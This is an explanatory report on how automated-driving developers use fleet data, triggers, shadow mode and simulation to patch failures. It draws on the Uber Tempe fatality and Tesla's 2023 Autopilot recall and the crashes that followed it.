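# Fleet Data Engines and Post-Incident Patches in Automated Driving

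## Requirements, learned driving software and the loop that updates it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a human driver supervising. Driver assistance steers and controls speed while a person supervises and remains responsible. Developers of both keep changing the software long after the vehicles enter service. They collect recordings of unusual events from their fleets, add them to the software's training data and to the simulated tests it must pass, and send a new version to the vehicles wirelessly, or "over the air". Engineers call this cycle a data engine or data flywheel. A patch is a software change meant to correct a known failure. In the United States, some patches are also recalls, a manufacturer's formal remedy for a safety defect.

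A patch implies that the vehicle should have done or avoided something and that the old version failed to. Sometimes the developer had written that requirement down years earlier, but sometimes nobody stated it clearly until after a vehicle had hit someone. A retrospective requirement is one that somebody first states, or first makes testable, because an event in service exposed the gap. How much a data engine improves safety depends on whether such requirements arrive before or after an injury, and whether those that arrive after one stay in place.

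### Requirements and their tests

In safety engineering, a requirement states what a system must do or avoid, in terms that engineers can test. For example, "From 50 km/h on dry asphalt, the car must stop within 15 metres" is a requirement because engineers can measure the stopping distance, whereas "The car must brake well" is too vague to test. Engineers start with hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, set a safety goal for each, and split the goals into requirements for brakes, sensors and software. They link every requirement to at least one test and record the links, which is called traceability. They can then look up which tests to rerun when a requirement changes and which safety goal is at risk when a test fails.

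The process is usually drawn as a V. Requirements and design run down the left arm, from vehicle to component, and tests run up the right arm, each opposite the requirement it checks. Verification and validation both sit on the right arm and are easy to confuse. Verification checks a part against its written requirement, while validation checks that a part meeting the requirement does its job on the road. A patch can pass verification and fail validation if the requirement was the wrong one.

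### Examples in place of a specification

The V suits a brake because engineers can write down what a brake must do, but it suits a learned component less well. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from fitting numerical parameters to examples, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. No programmer writes the network's rules, because nobody knows how to write down which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians. Instead, an optimisation procedure adjusts millions of parameters until the outputs match the labels people attached to a large collection of images.

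The written specification stops at something like "detect pedestrians". Most of the requirement is in the training examples, the scenarios the developer tests, and the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system has to work. Changing any of these changes what the software has to do, even if no document changes.

In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker Qualcomm try to bring this material back under the V-model. They map each safety requirement and each aspect of the ODD to requirements on the dataset, such as minimum numbers of distinct objects or traffic signs, labels for partly hidden objects, and distances driven in different countries, by day and by night. A gap in the data, such as a lack of night images for a system meant to drive at night, then counts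 as a safety problem in its own right. They also ask for training and test data to be independent, because a network can score well on scenes it has practically seen already if neighbouring frames of one video are split between the two. These measures help with conditions that somebody has thought to list. For other conditions, they rely on repeated safety analysis and on monitoring after release.

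The difference between the forms is clearer in a hypothetical case where a mattress has slid off a roof rack and lies in the middle lane of a freeway.

The requirement might be written as a rule: "The vehicle shall not drive over an object taller than 10 centimetres; it shall stop before the object or pass it in a free lane." This rule covers mattresses, ladders, exhaust pipes and kinds of debris that no one has yet recorded. It does not describe how a mattress looks to a camera at 120 metres, at dusk or when folded double. It also does not specify what to do when a truck is following so closely that braking hard is more dangerous than hitting a foam mattress.

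A developer can express the requirement to avoid a mattress as a set of labelled examples, perhaps two thousand recordings in which someone has outlined the mattress and marked the path a careful driver would take around it. These recordings show what a mattress looks like, but not why the vehicle should avoid it. If nearly all the mattresses are white and lie flat in daylight, the developer has in effect asked the software to avoid pale rectangles by day. The recordings also don't specify how tall an object must be before it matters, or how often the vehicle may fail.

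The third form is a regression test, which a developer reruns on every new version to catch the return of an old failure. For example, a simulated car approaches a mattress at 65 mph with a truck 30 metres behind, and the version passes if the car touches neither. The test gives a pass or fail result, which the recordings lack. But it covers only one mattress, speed and arrangement of traffic, so a version that passes may still hit a brown mattress leaning against the barrier. A pass means even less if the training set includes the recording that inspired the test. Abbaspour and colleagues cite work on two public mapping datasets in which scores fell significantly when the test locations were absent from the training data.

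### One turn of the loop

Developers use this loop because of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together account for a substantial share of the risk. No ordinary budget would cover enough driving to encounter them by chance. In their survey *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2024) repeat a rough estimate that fully solving the long tail by accumulating data alone would take a mileage above 1,000 billion. They use it to argue for searching the data selectively.

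The search starts when a vehicle swerves late around the mattress, its human supervisor takes over, or it crashes, and onboard software saves a recording. Tesla uses in-vehicle triggers and a "shadow mode" for this. A network seldom learns much from one recording, so engineers look for similar ones. They have to decide whether to look for mattresses, soft debris, or anything that lies still in a freeway lane. This choice sets the scope of the requirement, and they may make it by writing a search query that no safety engineer reads.

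The data is then labelled. Large developers have one network propose the labels, which people or other software then check. Abbaspour and colleagues note that the errors of these labelling networks are hard to predict, which makes human review slow. Labelling errors directly harm training. For example, labelling a mattress as "road marking" trains the driving network to drive over it.

Retraining on the enlarged dataset changes parameters throughout the network, including those that helped it recognise ladders. The new version may therefore fail at something the previous version did correctly, which engineers call a regression. They use simulation to look for regressions and to check whether the original failure has been corrected. The simplest method replays the recording, but a recorded truck does not react if the new software brakes earlier. In closed-loop simulation, the software's actions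 affect what happens next, so the truck may or may not brake in response. Engineers also vary the scene. *Workflows for safety engineers*, guidance from the simulation standards body ASAM, lists replaying variants of a critical scenario seen on the road as a use of ASAM's scenario language.

A version that passes goes first to a few vehicles and then to more, so that an unexpected problem affects only a small part of the fleet. Developers then monitor the deployed version for problems to fix in the next update. Correct answers are not available while the vehicle drives, so they watch for drops in the network's confidence and for images that differ statistically from the training data. These signals help detect unfamiliar scenes, but they are much less effective when the network is confident and wrong about a scene it treats as ordinary. To find those errors, developers depend on later labelling,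 complaints or a collision.

### Known, unknown, safe, unsafe

Car makers already had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262. It deals with malfunctions, such as a dead sensor or a software fault, and assumes that the intended function is safe when nothing malfunctions. But a network can drive a car into a mattress without any part being broken. *Road vehicles* (2022), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard better known as ISO 21448, addresses such cases, and its introduction names machine learning as an area where they matter in particular. It attributes the hazards to an insufficient specification or to insufficient performance against it. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), the draft that preceded the standard, gives uncommon road signs as an example of a specification gap, and adds that such a gap can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life.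 Developers write a retrospective requirement when an unknown gap becomes known.

The standard sorts driving scenarios in the same spirit, by whether the developer knows of them and whether the system handles them safely. Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, an explanation by a maker of simulation software, describes the aim as fewer situations that are both unknown and unsafe, above all through turning unknown ones into known ones. With the mattress, the grid looks like this:

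| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The developer has tested a mattress by day, and the vehicle avoids it. | The developer has tested a mattress at night, and the vehicle brakes too late. |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has tested a rolled-up carpet, but the vehicle would avoid it. | Nobody has thought of a mattress still sliding along the road, and the vehicle would hit it. |

The data engine has to discover a scenario to move it from "unknown and unsafe" to "known and unsafe", and only a working patch then moves it to "known and safe". A discovery counts the same in the grid whether it comes from simulation or a collision. A regression moves a scenario from safe back to unsafe, but the developer continues to count it as safe until a test or an accident reveals the change. No one can list the scenarios that are still unknown and unsafe, so a developer can count only those already discovered,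 not those that remain.

### Tempe, March 2018

A death in Arizona shows how hard it is to define "known". On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental ADS built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A test operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), identifies the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and lists ATG's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

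The software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and at each switch it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore predicted that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, states that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report makes a slightly narrower claim. It says the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock, but might have predicted such a path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

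ATG's staff knew that pedestrians cross there and everywhere else. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and ATG trained them for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators could also tag unusual events on a tablet, and ATG regularly reviewed camera recordings when developing the software, so it already had much of the raw material for a data engine. Yet it required only its operators, not its software, to handle jaywalkers. Reviewing past crashes would not have led ATG to add a software requirement either. According to NTSB, no ATG vehicle had struck a pedestrian in the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, so an update process based only on collisions would have had no relevant case before the fatal crash.

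ATG then changed the software to treat midblock crossing as a possible goal for a pedestrian and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. When engineers ran the September 2018 version on the circumstances of the crash, it braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This was a good regression test, but the developer ran it only on the event it had patched for, so it provides little evidence of how the software would respond to other pedestrians on other roads.

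### What a patch can correct

The Tempe fix involved at least three different kinds of correction, each needing a different remedy, rather than the addition of one missing requirement.

The requirements did not cover midblock crossings. Someone has to notice and state such a gap before anyone can collect data or write a test for it.

The requirement to brake for hazards also conflicted with the requirement to avoid violent braking for hazards that were not there. ATG had settled this with a one-second pause before any emergency braking, during which the software rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. In Tempe, the pause used up most of the last 1.2 seconds before impact. More data does not resolve a conflict like this, because somebody must decide which error is worse. ATG later dropped the pause and, according to NTSB, reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing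 at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

Performing a known requirement badly is a different kind of failure. The software already had a "pedestrian" category but failed to apply it to a pedestrian. More examples, better sensors or a better network may help, and the data engine is best suited to this kind of failure.

The fourth kind is the regression, in which a new software version makes something worse, as when a network learns to recognize mattresses and starts to miss ladders. The remedy is to rerun the old tests, if they exist. The Tempe case is similar, but no software update caused the problem. ATG had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two sets of radar might interfere, and NTSB found that the replacement was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the factory system. A release note such as "improved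 response to road debris" could describe a correction of any of the four kinds.

The Tempe crash is consistent with two interpretations of the loop. In the convergence interpretation, fleets meet most dangerous situations first as near misses or simulated failures, each turn of the loop permanently removes some of them, and harm per mile falls to a level that people can accept. Tempe would then be an early, harmful turn by an immature developer. In the patching-after-harm interpretation, the accident that reveals a requirement also determines its scope, related situations go unaddressed until they cause accidents of their own, and new roads and software versions keep adding more of them.

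The readings imply different outcomes for later fleets. If the loop converges, fixes should mostly come before injuries, patched failures should not recur, and new kinds of failure should become rarer per mile driven. A falling crash rate alone would not show convergence, because vehicles can improve steadily in common situations while rare ones remain as dangerous as before.

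## Tesla's data engine and shadow mode

Tesla's engineers have argued in public for the convergence interpretation since at least 2019, based on the number of cars Tesla has on the road. Customers driving its camera-equipped cars encounter snow, roadworks and loose animals every day, while a developer with a test fleet has to pay for every mile. The idea is older than the detailed method. Fortune (2015) compared Tesla's cars with a thermostat that learns its owner's habits and improves through software updates.

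Andrej Karpathy, who then led the training of Tesla's neural networks, explained the method at the company's Autonomy Day on 22 April 2019. *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event* (Reisinger, 2019) reported that executives also predicted at the event when fully self-driving cars would take to the road. In *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, an unofficial transcript by pharath, Karpathy starts with a network trained on randomly chosen images. Most showed a straight highway, so the network also predicted straight lanes on a curving residential street. To correct this, the team had to find more images of curves, label them and train the network on them, because it could not directly tell the network that the painted lines mattered and the trees did not.

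### How a trigger selects recordings

A trigger is a condition that software in the car checks. When the condition holds, the car saves a short recording and uploads it. Some triggers are simple, such as a driver switching off Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. Others, such as a tunnel exit or a tyre lying in the road, are harder to detect. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a European patent that goes back to a 2018 US filing, describes a way to detect them.

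The car already runs a layered neural network. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called features, and the last layer produces what the driving software needs, such as lane positions. The network may have no output for "tunnel exit", but its intermediate features can still contain evidence of one, because they hold more information about the image than the final output does. In one of the patent's examples, the second-to-last layer has 64 numbers and the final output has 32.

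To build a trigger, engineers collect perhaps a hundred or a thousand images, some with a tunnel exit and some without, and run them through a copy of the car's network. They then fit a small classifier to the features. In its simplest form, the classifier is a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ + b

Here f₁ to fₙ are the features, the weights w₁ to wₙ measure how strongly each feature indicates a tunnel exit, and b is a constant. One example in the patent has 1,024 features. The car has already computed these features, so a trigger of this size adds only about a thousand multiplications per image, and a car can run twenty, forty or more triggers at once.

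The car keeps an image if its score exceeds a threshold. For example, on a scale from −1 to +1 with a threshold of 0.5, it keeps an image that scores 0.7, which probably shows a tunnel exit. Engineers can reduce the number of recordings by restricting a trigger to dawn and dusk, to one type of road, or to the moments after a driver has switched off automated driving. They can also allow at most one recording every 30 minutes, which reduces duplicates. The car sends the remaining recordings over Wi-Fi or a mobile network, along with details such as location, time and speed.

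After the cars upload the data, people or a more accurate network discard the false hits, and the rest enter the cycle of labelling, retraining and release. The retrained network produces different features, so engineers have to replace the triggers they fitted to the old ones.

Tesla can send a trigger to its cars without changing the software that drives them. Karpathy gives the example of a trigger for cobblestones, which could start returning images within minutes. Tesla could therefore investigate a suspected weakness much faster than it could correct one. A classifier fitted to a few hundred images will miss many real cases. The patent partly addresses this. When several cars report the same thing in the same place, the server can instruct other cars nearby to upload their images regardless of the classifier's score.

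Tesla's cars may differ in detail from what the patent claims, but Karpathy confirmed the general design in his talk, including the ability to search the fleet for images that resemble a given example.

### A bicycle on the back of a car

When Karpathy joined Tesla, its network detected a car with a bicycle on a rear rack as two separate objects, a car and a bicycle. This was correct in a sense, but the planning software, which predicts where other objects will go and chooses a path, then had to account for a bicycle travelling at the speed of the car in front.

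Somebody had to notice the problem and set the requirement that a car with a bicycle on its back counts as one car. The team then used a few images of the error to query the fleet for similar ones. Karpathy showed six of the results, all with bicycles on the backs of cars. Annotators labelled each as a single car, engineers retrained the network on the larger dataset, and the detector improved. In the general version of the loop, the images that revealed an error also become regression tests.

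Karpathy mentions no crash involving the bicycles, so this looks like a retrospective requirement that Tesla learned before any harm occurred. But its scope depended on the images, and pictures of rear racks don't show what the network should report for a bicycle on a roof or leaning against a parked van. The patent does mention bicycles on the front racks of buses, so Karpathy had thought about some similar cases.

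The correction could also make the network overlook a cyclist riding directly behind a car, because it has learned to ignore bicycle shapes there. To rule this out, engineers would need to run a second query for cyclists close behind cars and test the network on the results. Karpathy gave no error rates for either case.

### Shadow mode and the radar project

Tesla can put a new network into customers' cars before letting it drive. In shadow mode, the network receives live camera images and produces its usual outputs but sends no commands to the car. Other software compares the outputs with what happened, and a mismatch acts as a trigger.

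Karpathy's example was a network that predicts when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. Tesla first collected recordings in which a car had changed lanes. Software went back a second or so in each recording and labelled the car as about to cut in. This required no human annotation because the rest of the recording showed what the car did. Tesla trained a first version on about half a million images and ran it in shadow mode. When the network predicted a cut-in that didn't happen or missed one that did, the car uploaded the clip for the next round of training. The team repeated this until it was satisfied with the numbers of false alarms and misses, then let the network influence the driving.

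By 2021, Tesla was using the loop to eliminate radar and estimate the distance and speed of other vehicles from cameras alone. Karpathy presented the work at CVPR, a computer vision conference. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that Tesla compared the shadow network with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. After seven rounds in shadow mode, the dataset had one million ten-second videos (about 116 days of footage) with six billion labelled objects, and took up 1.5 petabytes. That averages about 6,000 labels per video, so the total presumably counts the same vehicle many times as it moves.

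TechTalks puts the number of triggers at more than 200, while *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR ‘21*, in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, gives 221, all implemented by hand. These figures describe one project in 2021, not Tesla's present system. A speaker in pharath's transcript *Tesla AI day 2021* gave different figures for the radar project's dataset, more than 10 billion labels on 2.5 million clips, perhaps because he was counting a later or wider dataset.

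At the same event, Tesla gave an example of how the loop corrects a failure. A truck had dropped snow in front of a Tesla, and the network lost track of the car ahead. Tesla queried the fleet for similar clips, and its labelling software processed 10,000 of them within a week, a task that a speaker estimated would have taken people several months. The software could work out where a hidden vehicle had been by using later frames in which it was visible again. The team collected and labelled clips this way for about 200 different conditions.

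Tesla also rebuilt failures as simulated scenes, so every later version had to meet the same standard. It ran more than a million evaluations a week on proposed code changes, although that number does not measure how many different situations the evaluations covered.

### One network for the whole task

The 2021 network had a shared core with separate branches for lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and other tasks. Karpathy pointed out that engineers could improve one branch without affecting the others, and so did not have to revalidate them. Tesla has since given up this separation. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), the company's vice president of AI, described a single end-to-end network, which takes in camera video and outputs steering and acceleration.

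Elluswamy argues for learning from human driving on the grounds that people cannot write down good driving as rules. He showed a car that moved into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. One rule could forbid the oncoming lane and another could penalise puddles, but the right choice also depends on whether traffic is coming and how far ahead the car can see. Recordings of human driving contain thousands of such compromises, so nobody has to spell them out.

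This changes how engineers correct errors. An end-to-end network does not have to output the bicycle on the rack as an object, so no annotator has to decide whether it belongs to the car. Engineers can instead add recordings of people calmly following such cars. But the requirement is then harder to identify from the data, since the recordings also show those drivers' speeds, distances and habits. Engineers can still make the network output objects or explanations for debugging. Without separate branches, they also have to rerun the old tests for the whole driving task after every change.

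Tesla's method of selecting data has changed less. Elluswamy (2026) says in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that the fleet can produce about 500 years of driving every day, most of it uneventful. Tesla picks out the interesting parts in the car and uploads only those. In a 2025 talk, Elluswamy said it does this with explicit triggers, small networks aimed at specific scenarios, and comparisons of what the model predicted with what then happened. He wants enough variety to keep the network, which reduces roughly two billion units of input to two outputs, from learning coincidences. For example, it should brake because the car in front is signalling, not because of something else that often appears in the same pictures.

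Tesla's view of simulation has changed the most. At Autonomy Day, a speaker compared simulation to grading one's own homework and doubted that anyone could make it match reality. By 2025, Tesla had trained a second neural network as a "world simulator". It takes recent video and a driving action and generates the next images for all eight cameras. The simulation is closed-loop because the driving network responds to these images with a new action, which the simulator uses to generate the next ones.

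Engineers use simulation to run new software on old failures, some of them a year old. In one case, the car drove too close to a pedestrian with a dog and the human driver intervened. In simulation, the newer network moved the car aside earlier. Elluswamy remarked that a stop sign had vanished from the simulation but said it was not important there. He may well be right, but somebody has to judge whether such errors matter in every replay. Engineers can also add events that never happened, such as a car cutting across, and can penalise simulated collisions during training.

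Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part of the work. He argues the simulator can check the driving network independently because Tesla trains the two differently, but he also says they learn from shared data. If the fleet has never recorded how people behave around an overturned tanker, both networks may have the same gap.

In the 2026 talk, he also said that cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable driver assistance system, travelled at least twice as far between collisions as cars driven manually, both on and off the highway. He put the distance at "billions of miles" but gave no exact figure. The comparison cannot show how FSD would perform alone, because it measures the software together with an alert supervisor and owners choose when to switch FSD on.

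### What disagreement can reveal

When asked at CVPR, Karpathy doubted that Tesla could automate the creation of triggers. He said that general triggers would not match the ways the network fails, and that a person has to realise that entering or leaving a tunnel might be difficult. Dynamically Typed suggests switched-off traffic lights on the back of a moving truck as a possible 222nd trigger, but someone would have to encounter such a truck to think of it. Tesla also has triggers that don't require anyone to anticipate a specific situation, including low confidence, a driver's intervention and a conflict between cameras. These can catch a situation that nobody has listed, provided that it produces one of these signals.

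A disagreement between the shadow network and the driver also doesn't show which was right. If the network would have braked and the driver did not, the driver may have overlooked a child, or the network may have misclassified a shadow as one. A cut-in prediction can be checked against the next few seconds, when the other car either changes lanes or stays where it is. There is no comparable check on how the car itself should have driven. A driver who passes a cyclist too closely usually doesn't cause a collision, and if Tesla uses that path as the correct answer, the network learns to pass cyclists too closely. Karpathy acknowledged in 2019 that Tesla might want to imitate only the better drivers, but to select them, it needs a standard of good driving that does not come from the recordings.

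Errors that the human and the software share are even harder to detect, because they produce no disagreement. The table covers a hypothetical million encounters in which the software and human drivers each make 1,000 errors. It compares a case in which these errors are unrelated with one in which half of them coincide.

| | Unrelated errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
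| Driver errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both wrong in the same way | 1 | 500 |
| Disagreements | 1,998 | 1,000 |

The software is equally bad in both columns, but the number of disagreements falls by half, so a team that measured progress by disagreement would think the software had improved. Software and drivers are likely to share errors because glare, darkness and parked vans hide things from both cameras and eyes, and because imitation trains the software to do what drivers do, including their mistakes. Comparisons with radar or later frames can expose some shared errors, as they did for vehicles hidden by snow. They are less useful for catching habits such as driving too fast past a row of parked cars, which seems safe until a child runs out.

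Shadow mode also cannot show the consequences of the network's own steering, and better triggers cannot remove this limit. If the shadow network steers 0.2 degrees further left than the driver, the comparison shows only a tiny, constant difference, because every new image comes from the driver's position in the middle of the lane. If the network were in control at 30 metres per second, the same error would carry the car about a metre to the left within ten seconds unless the network corrected it. It may not have learned to do so, since attentive drivers seldom provide examples of recovering from that position. Other road users would also react to the drifting car, and the network would have to respond to them.

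Elluswamy warned in 2025 that a network trained on human driving can look excellent when engineers compare its outputs with recordings and still drive poorly. Closed-loop simulation addresses this problem, but only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the consequences of the network's actions. Shadow mode therefore provides much better evidence that a network can recognise a vehicle than that it can drive around one.

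### Whether the larger fleet wins

Karpathy ended his 2019 talk with increasingly strange images from the fleet: bicycles on cars, cars on cars, overturned cars and airborne cars. He argued that a developer's progress on the last few "nines" of reliability is proportional to how often it meets such situations, and that Tesla should win because it meets them far more often than anyone else.

The expected number of useful recordings is r × M × d, where r is how often a situation occurs per mile, M is the number of miles and d is the chance that a trigger catches it. At an assumed average of 30 mph, 500 years of driving a day comes to about 130 million miles. A situation that occurs once in 100 million miles would then turn up more than once a day. If triggers catch one such case in a hundred, Tesla still gets a recording about every eleven weeks. If they never catch it, Tesla gets no recordings,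 even with a fleet ten times as large.

A larger fleet increases M, but r depends on who is driving. A careful driver slows down before a blind junction or waves a pedestrian across, so the situation that would have tested the software never develops. A supervisor who takes over ends the test just before the software's mistake would have had consequences. Some situations rarely arise with a person at the wheel, such as a police officer trying to direct an empty car. Repeated supervised trips can also prove very little, as with Uber's many trips along the Tempe route before the fatal crash.

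Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, similarly objects that a simulator trained from scratch on a company's own road data learns only from limited experience. Waymo bases its own simulator on Genie 3, a model pretrained on a very large and varied set of videos. The argument favors Waymo, which doesn't have millions of customers' cars to collect data from, but it also applies to Tesla, because even a huge fleet records only what its cars encounter.

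The size of Tesla's fleet helps most with problems that don't depend on who is driving. Falling snow and a bicycle on a rack look the same on camera whether a person or the software is driving, and Tesla's examples of successful corrections are mostly of this kind. Its driverless service in Austin can provide experience of driving without a person at the wheel, which customers' cars lack. Elluswamy said early in 2026 that passengers there could ride without a safety monitor, but this was in one city, while the customer fleet drives almost everywhere. In customers' cars, safety still depended on the driver, and Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall concerned the controls meant to keep the driver attentive.

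## Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall and the crashes that followed it

After examining crashes such as Teslas driving into parked fire engines, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that Autopilot did not meet the requirement to keep drivers attentive enough to take over. NHTSA focused on the driver even though such crashes may seem like something the data engine could fix with more pictures of parked fire engines.

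### From parked emergency vehicles to inattentive drivers

NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which steers the car, with a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. In June 2022 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of a defect investigation. In its *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*, NHTSA said it would do further work on driver engagement and other human factors.

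NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported through August 2023. According to *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the document that closed the investigation, the agency set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In 145, the car left a wet or otherwise slippery road. In the remaining 111, the driver had inadvertently switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, and the car drifted out of its lane with the cruise control still on. All 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people, were in the first group.

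NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) includes 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. That time was at least five seconds in 59 of them, and more than ten in 19 of those 59. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path in plain view.

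These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on driver engagement. In V-model terms, the checks could pass verification but fail validation, because a driver could meet the written criterion without being ready to take over. NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to steer and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted, whereas the other manufacturers' systems it tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that does so much of the driving. The crashes show that some inattentive drivers passed the checks, but not how often drivers were inattentive overall or how many crashes Autopilot prevented.

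In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla said it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis but was voluntarily recalling 2,031,220 vehicles to resolve the investigation. It described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", and stressed that the driver is the operator and must stay attentive with hands on the wheel. NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable. If a manufacturer can foresee misuse, it must design the car to prevent it, even though the driver also has a duty to avoid it.

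### What the update changed

Tesla began sending out the remedy in December 2023. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, lists five parts:

| Problem | Change in the update | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that Autosteer is off | Optional single-pull activation; overriding the steering then also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road; drivers can reverse it, even while driving |
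| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic controls | Drivers can still use it there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they engage it | More monitoring just after engagement | Tesla later changed the sensitivity and the time window |
| Drivers drift away from the task | One-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on the cabin camera | Acts only after repeated lapses that the car detects |
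| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The single-pull option addressed inadvertent steering overrides, a cause of crashes that NHTSA had traced in detail. Of the 55 inadvertent overrides it analysed more closely, 43 ended in a crash less than five seconds after the driver's steering cancelled Autosteer. Tesla made the protection optional, so drivers had to recognise for themselves that they might one day be confused about what the car was doing.

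NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 vehicles as remedied, or 98.8 percent of those recalled, a rate that would be hard to reach if owners had to visit a workshop. But this figure measures software installations, not whether drivers watch the road more.

### Crashes in updated cars

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and, the same day, opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to examine whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) explains that the agency had already identified 20 crashes in cars with the update installed, none with a recorded injury. The crashes fell into all three groups, with nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five inadvertent overrides.

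NHTSA's engineers tested updated and older cars with the camera obscured and found no difference in when the driver warnings began. Tesla had also released two updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one to address high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall, and later asked the company why the recall had left out these fixes.

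Twenty crashes in just over four months show that the old types of crash continued after the update, but not whether they became rarer. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot engaged, separately for cars with and without the remedy. The agency does not appear to have published a result or closed the query by November 2026.

The query excludes FSD, although drivers in similar crashes have said they were using it. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes one such crash in Fairfield, California, in October 2026. A Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a freeway closure and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not independently confirmed that it was active.

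Claims about whether driver assistance was engaged in a crash need checking. After a Tesla killed a woman in her Texas home in June 2026, local authorities first reported that it was engaged. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports the preliminary finding that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator fully, as Tesla had said. Tesla's own data have confirmed that driver assistance was on in other crashes, including a New Jersey crash that Lambert (2026) describes in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in federal filings, but redactions limit what outsiders can learn about the causes.

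### Why recordings of the road miss the defect

If a Tesla on Autopilot passes a parked fire engine safely, the outside cameras record the same scene whether the driver is watching or asleep. The driver's state makes a difference only when the software makes a mistake, because an attentive driver then takes over, which triggers a recording. If the driver is inattentive and doesn't take over, the data engine loses one of its main signals in the cases where it would be most useful.

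The rate of crashes caused this way is roughly e × u, where e is the number of software errors per million miles that require the driver to step in, and u is the share of them that the driver misses. If a hypothetical fleet has 10 such errors per million miles and drivers miss 1 percent of them, there are 9.9 interventions and 0.1 crashes per million miles. Better software then reduces the errors to one, but drivers come to trust it and miss 10 percent. Interventions fall by more than 90 percent, to 0.9, but the crash rate is still 0.1. A developer therefore cannot judge a supervised system by its software errors alone.

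More pictures of fire engines would lower e. To lower u, a developer needs data on where drivers look, how fast they respond to a warning, and how both change after months of uneventful driving. Tesla has some of this data from cabin cameras and steering-wheel warnings. But if the developer counts drivers as attentive whenever they satisfy the monitoring system, the monitoring will appear to work whether or not they are watching the road. NHTSA found the gap by comparing drivers' behaviour with an outside standard, which was when an attentive person could have seen the hazard.

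Crashes provide such a comparison too, but Tesla did not learn of all of them. NHTSA found that the company received data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only if the car had a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna. Airbags deploy in about 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. Tesla identified only nine warranty claims that might relate to the defect. Tesla has also filed formal crash reports late. When NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of the delays, Tesla attributed them to a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed.

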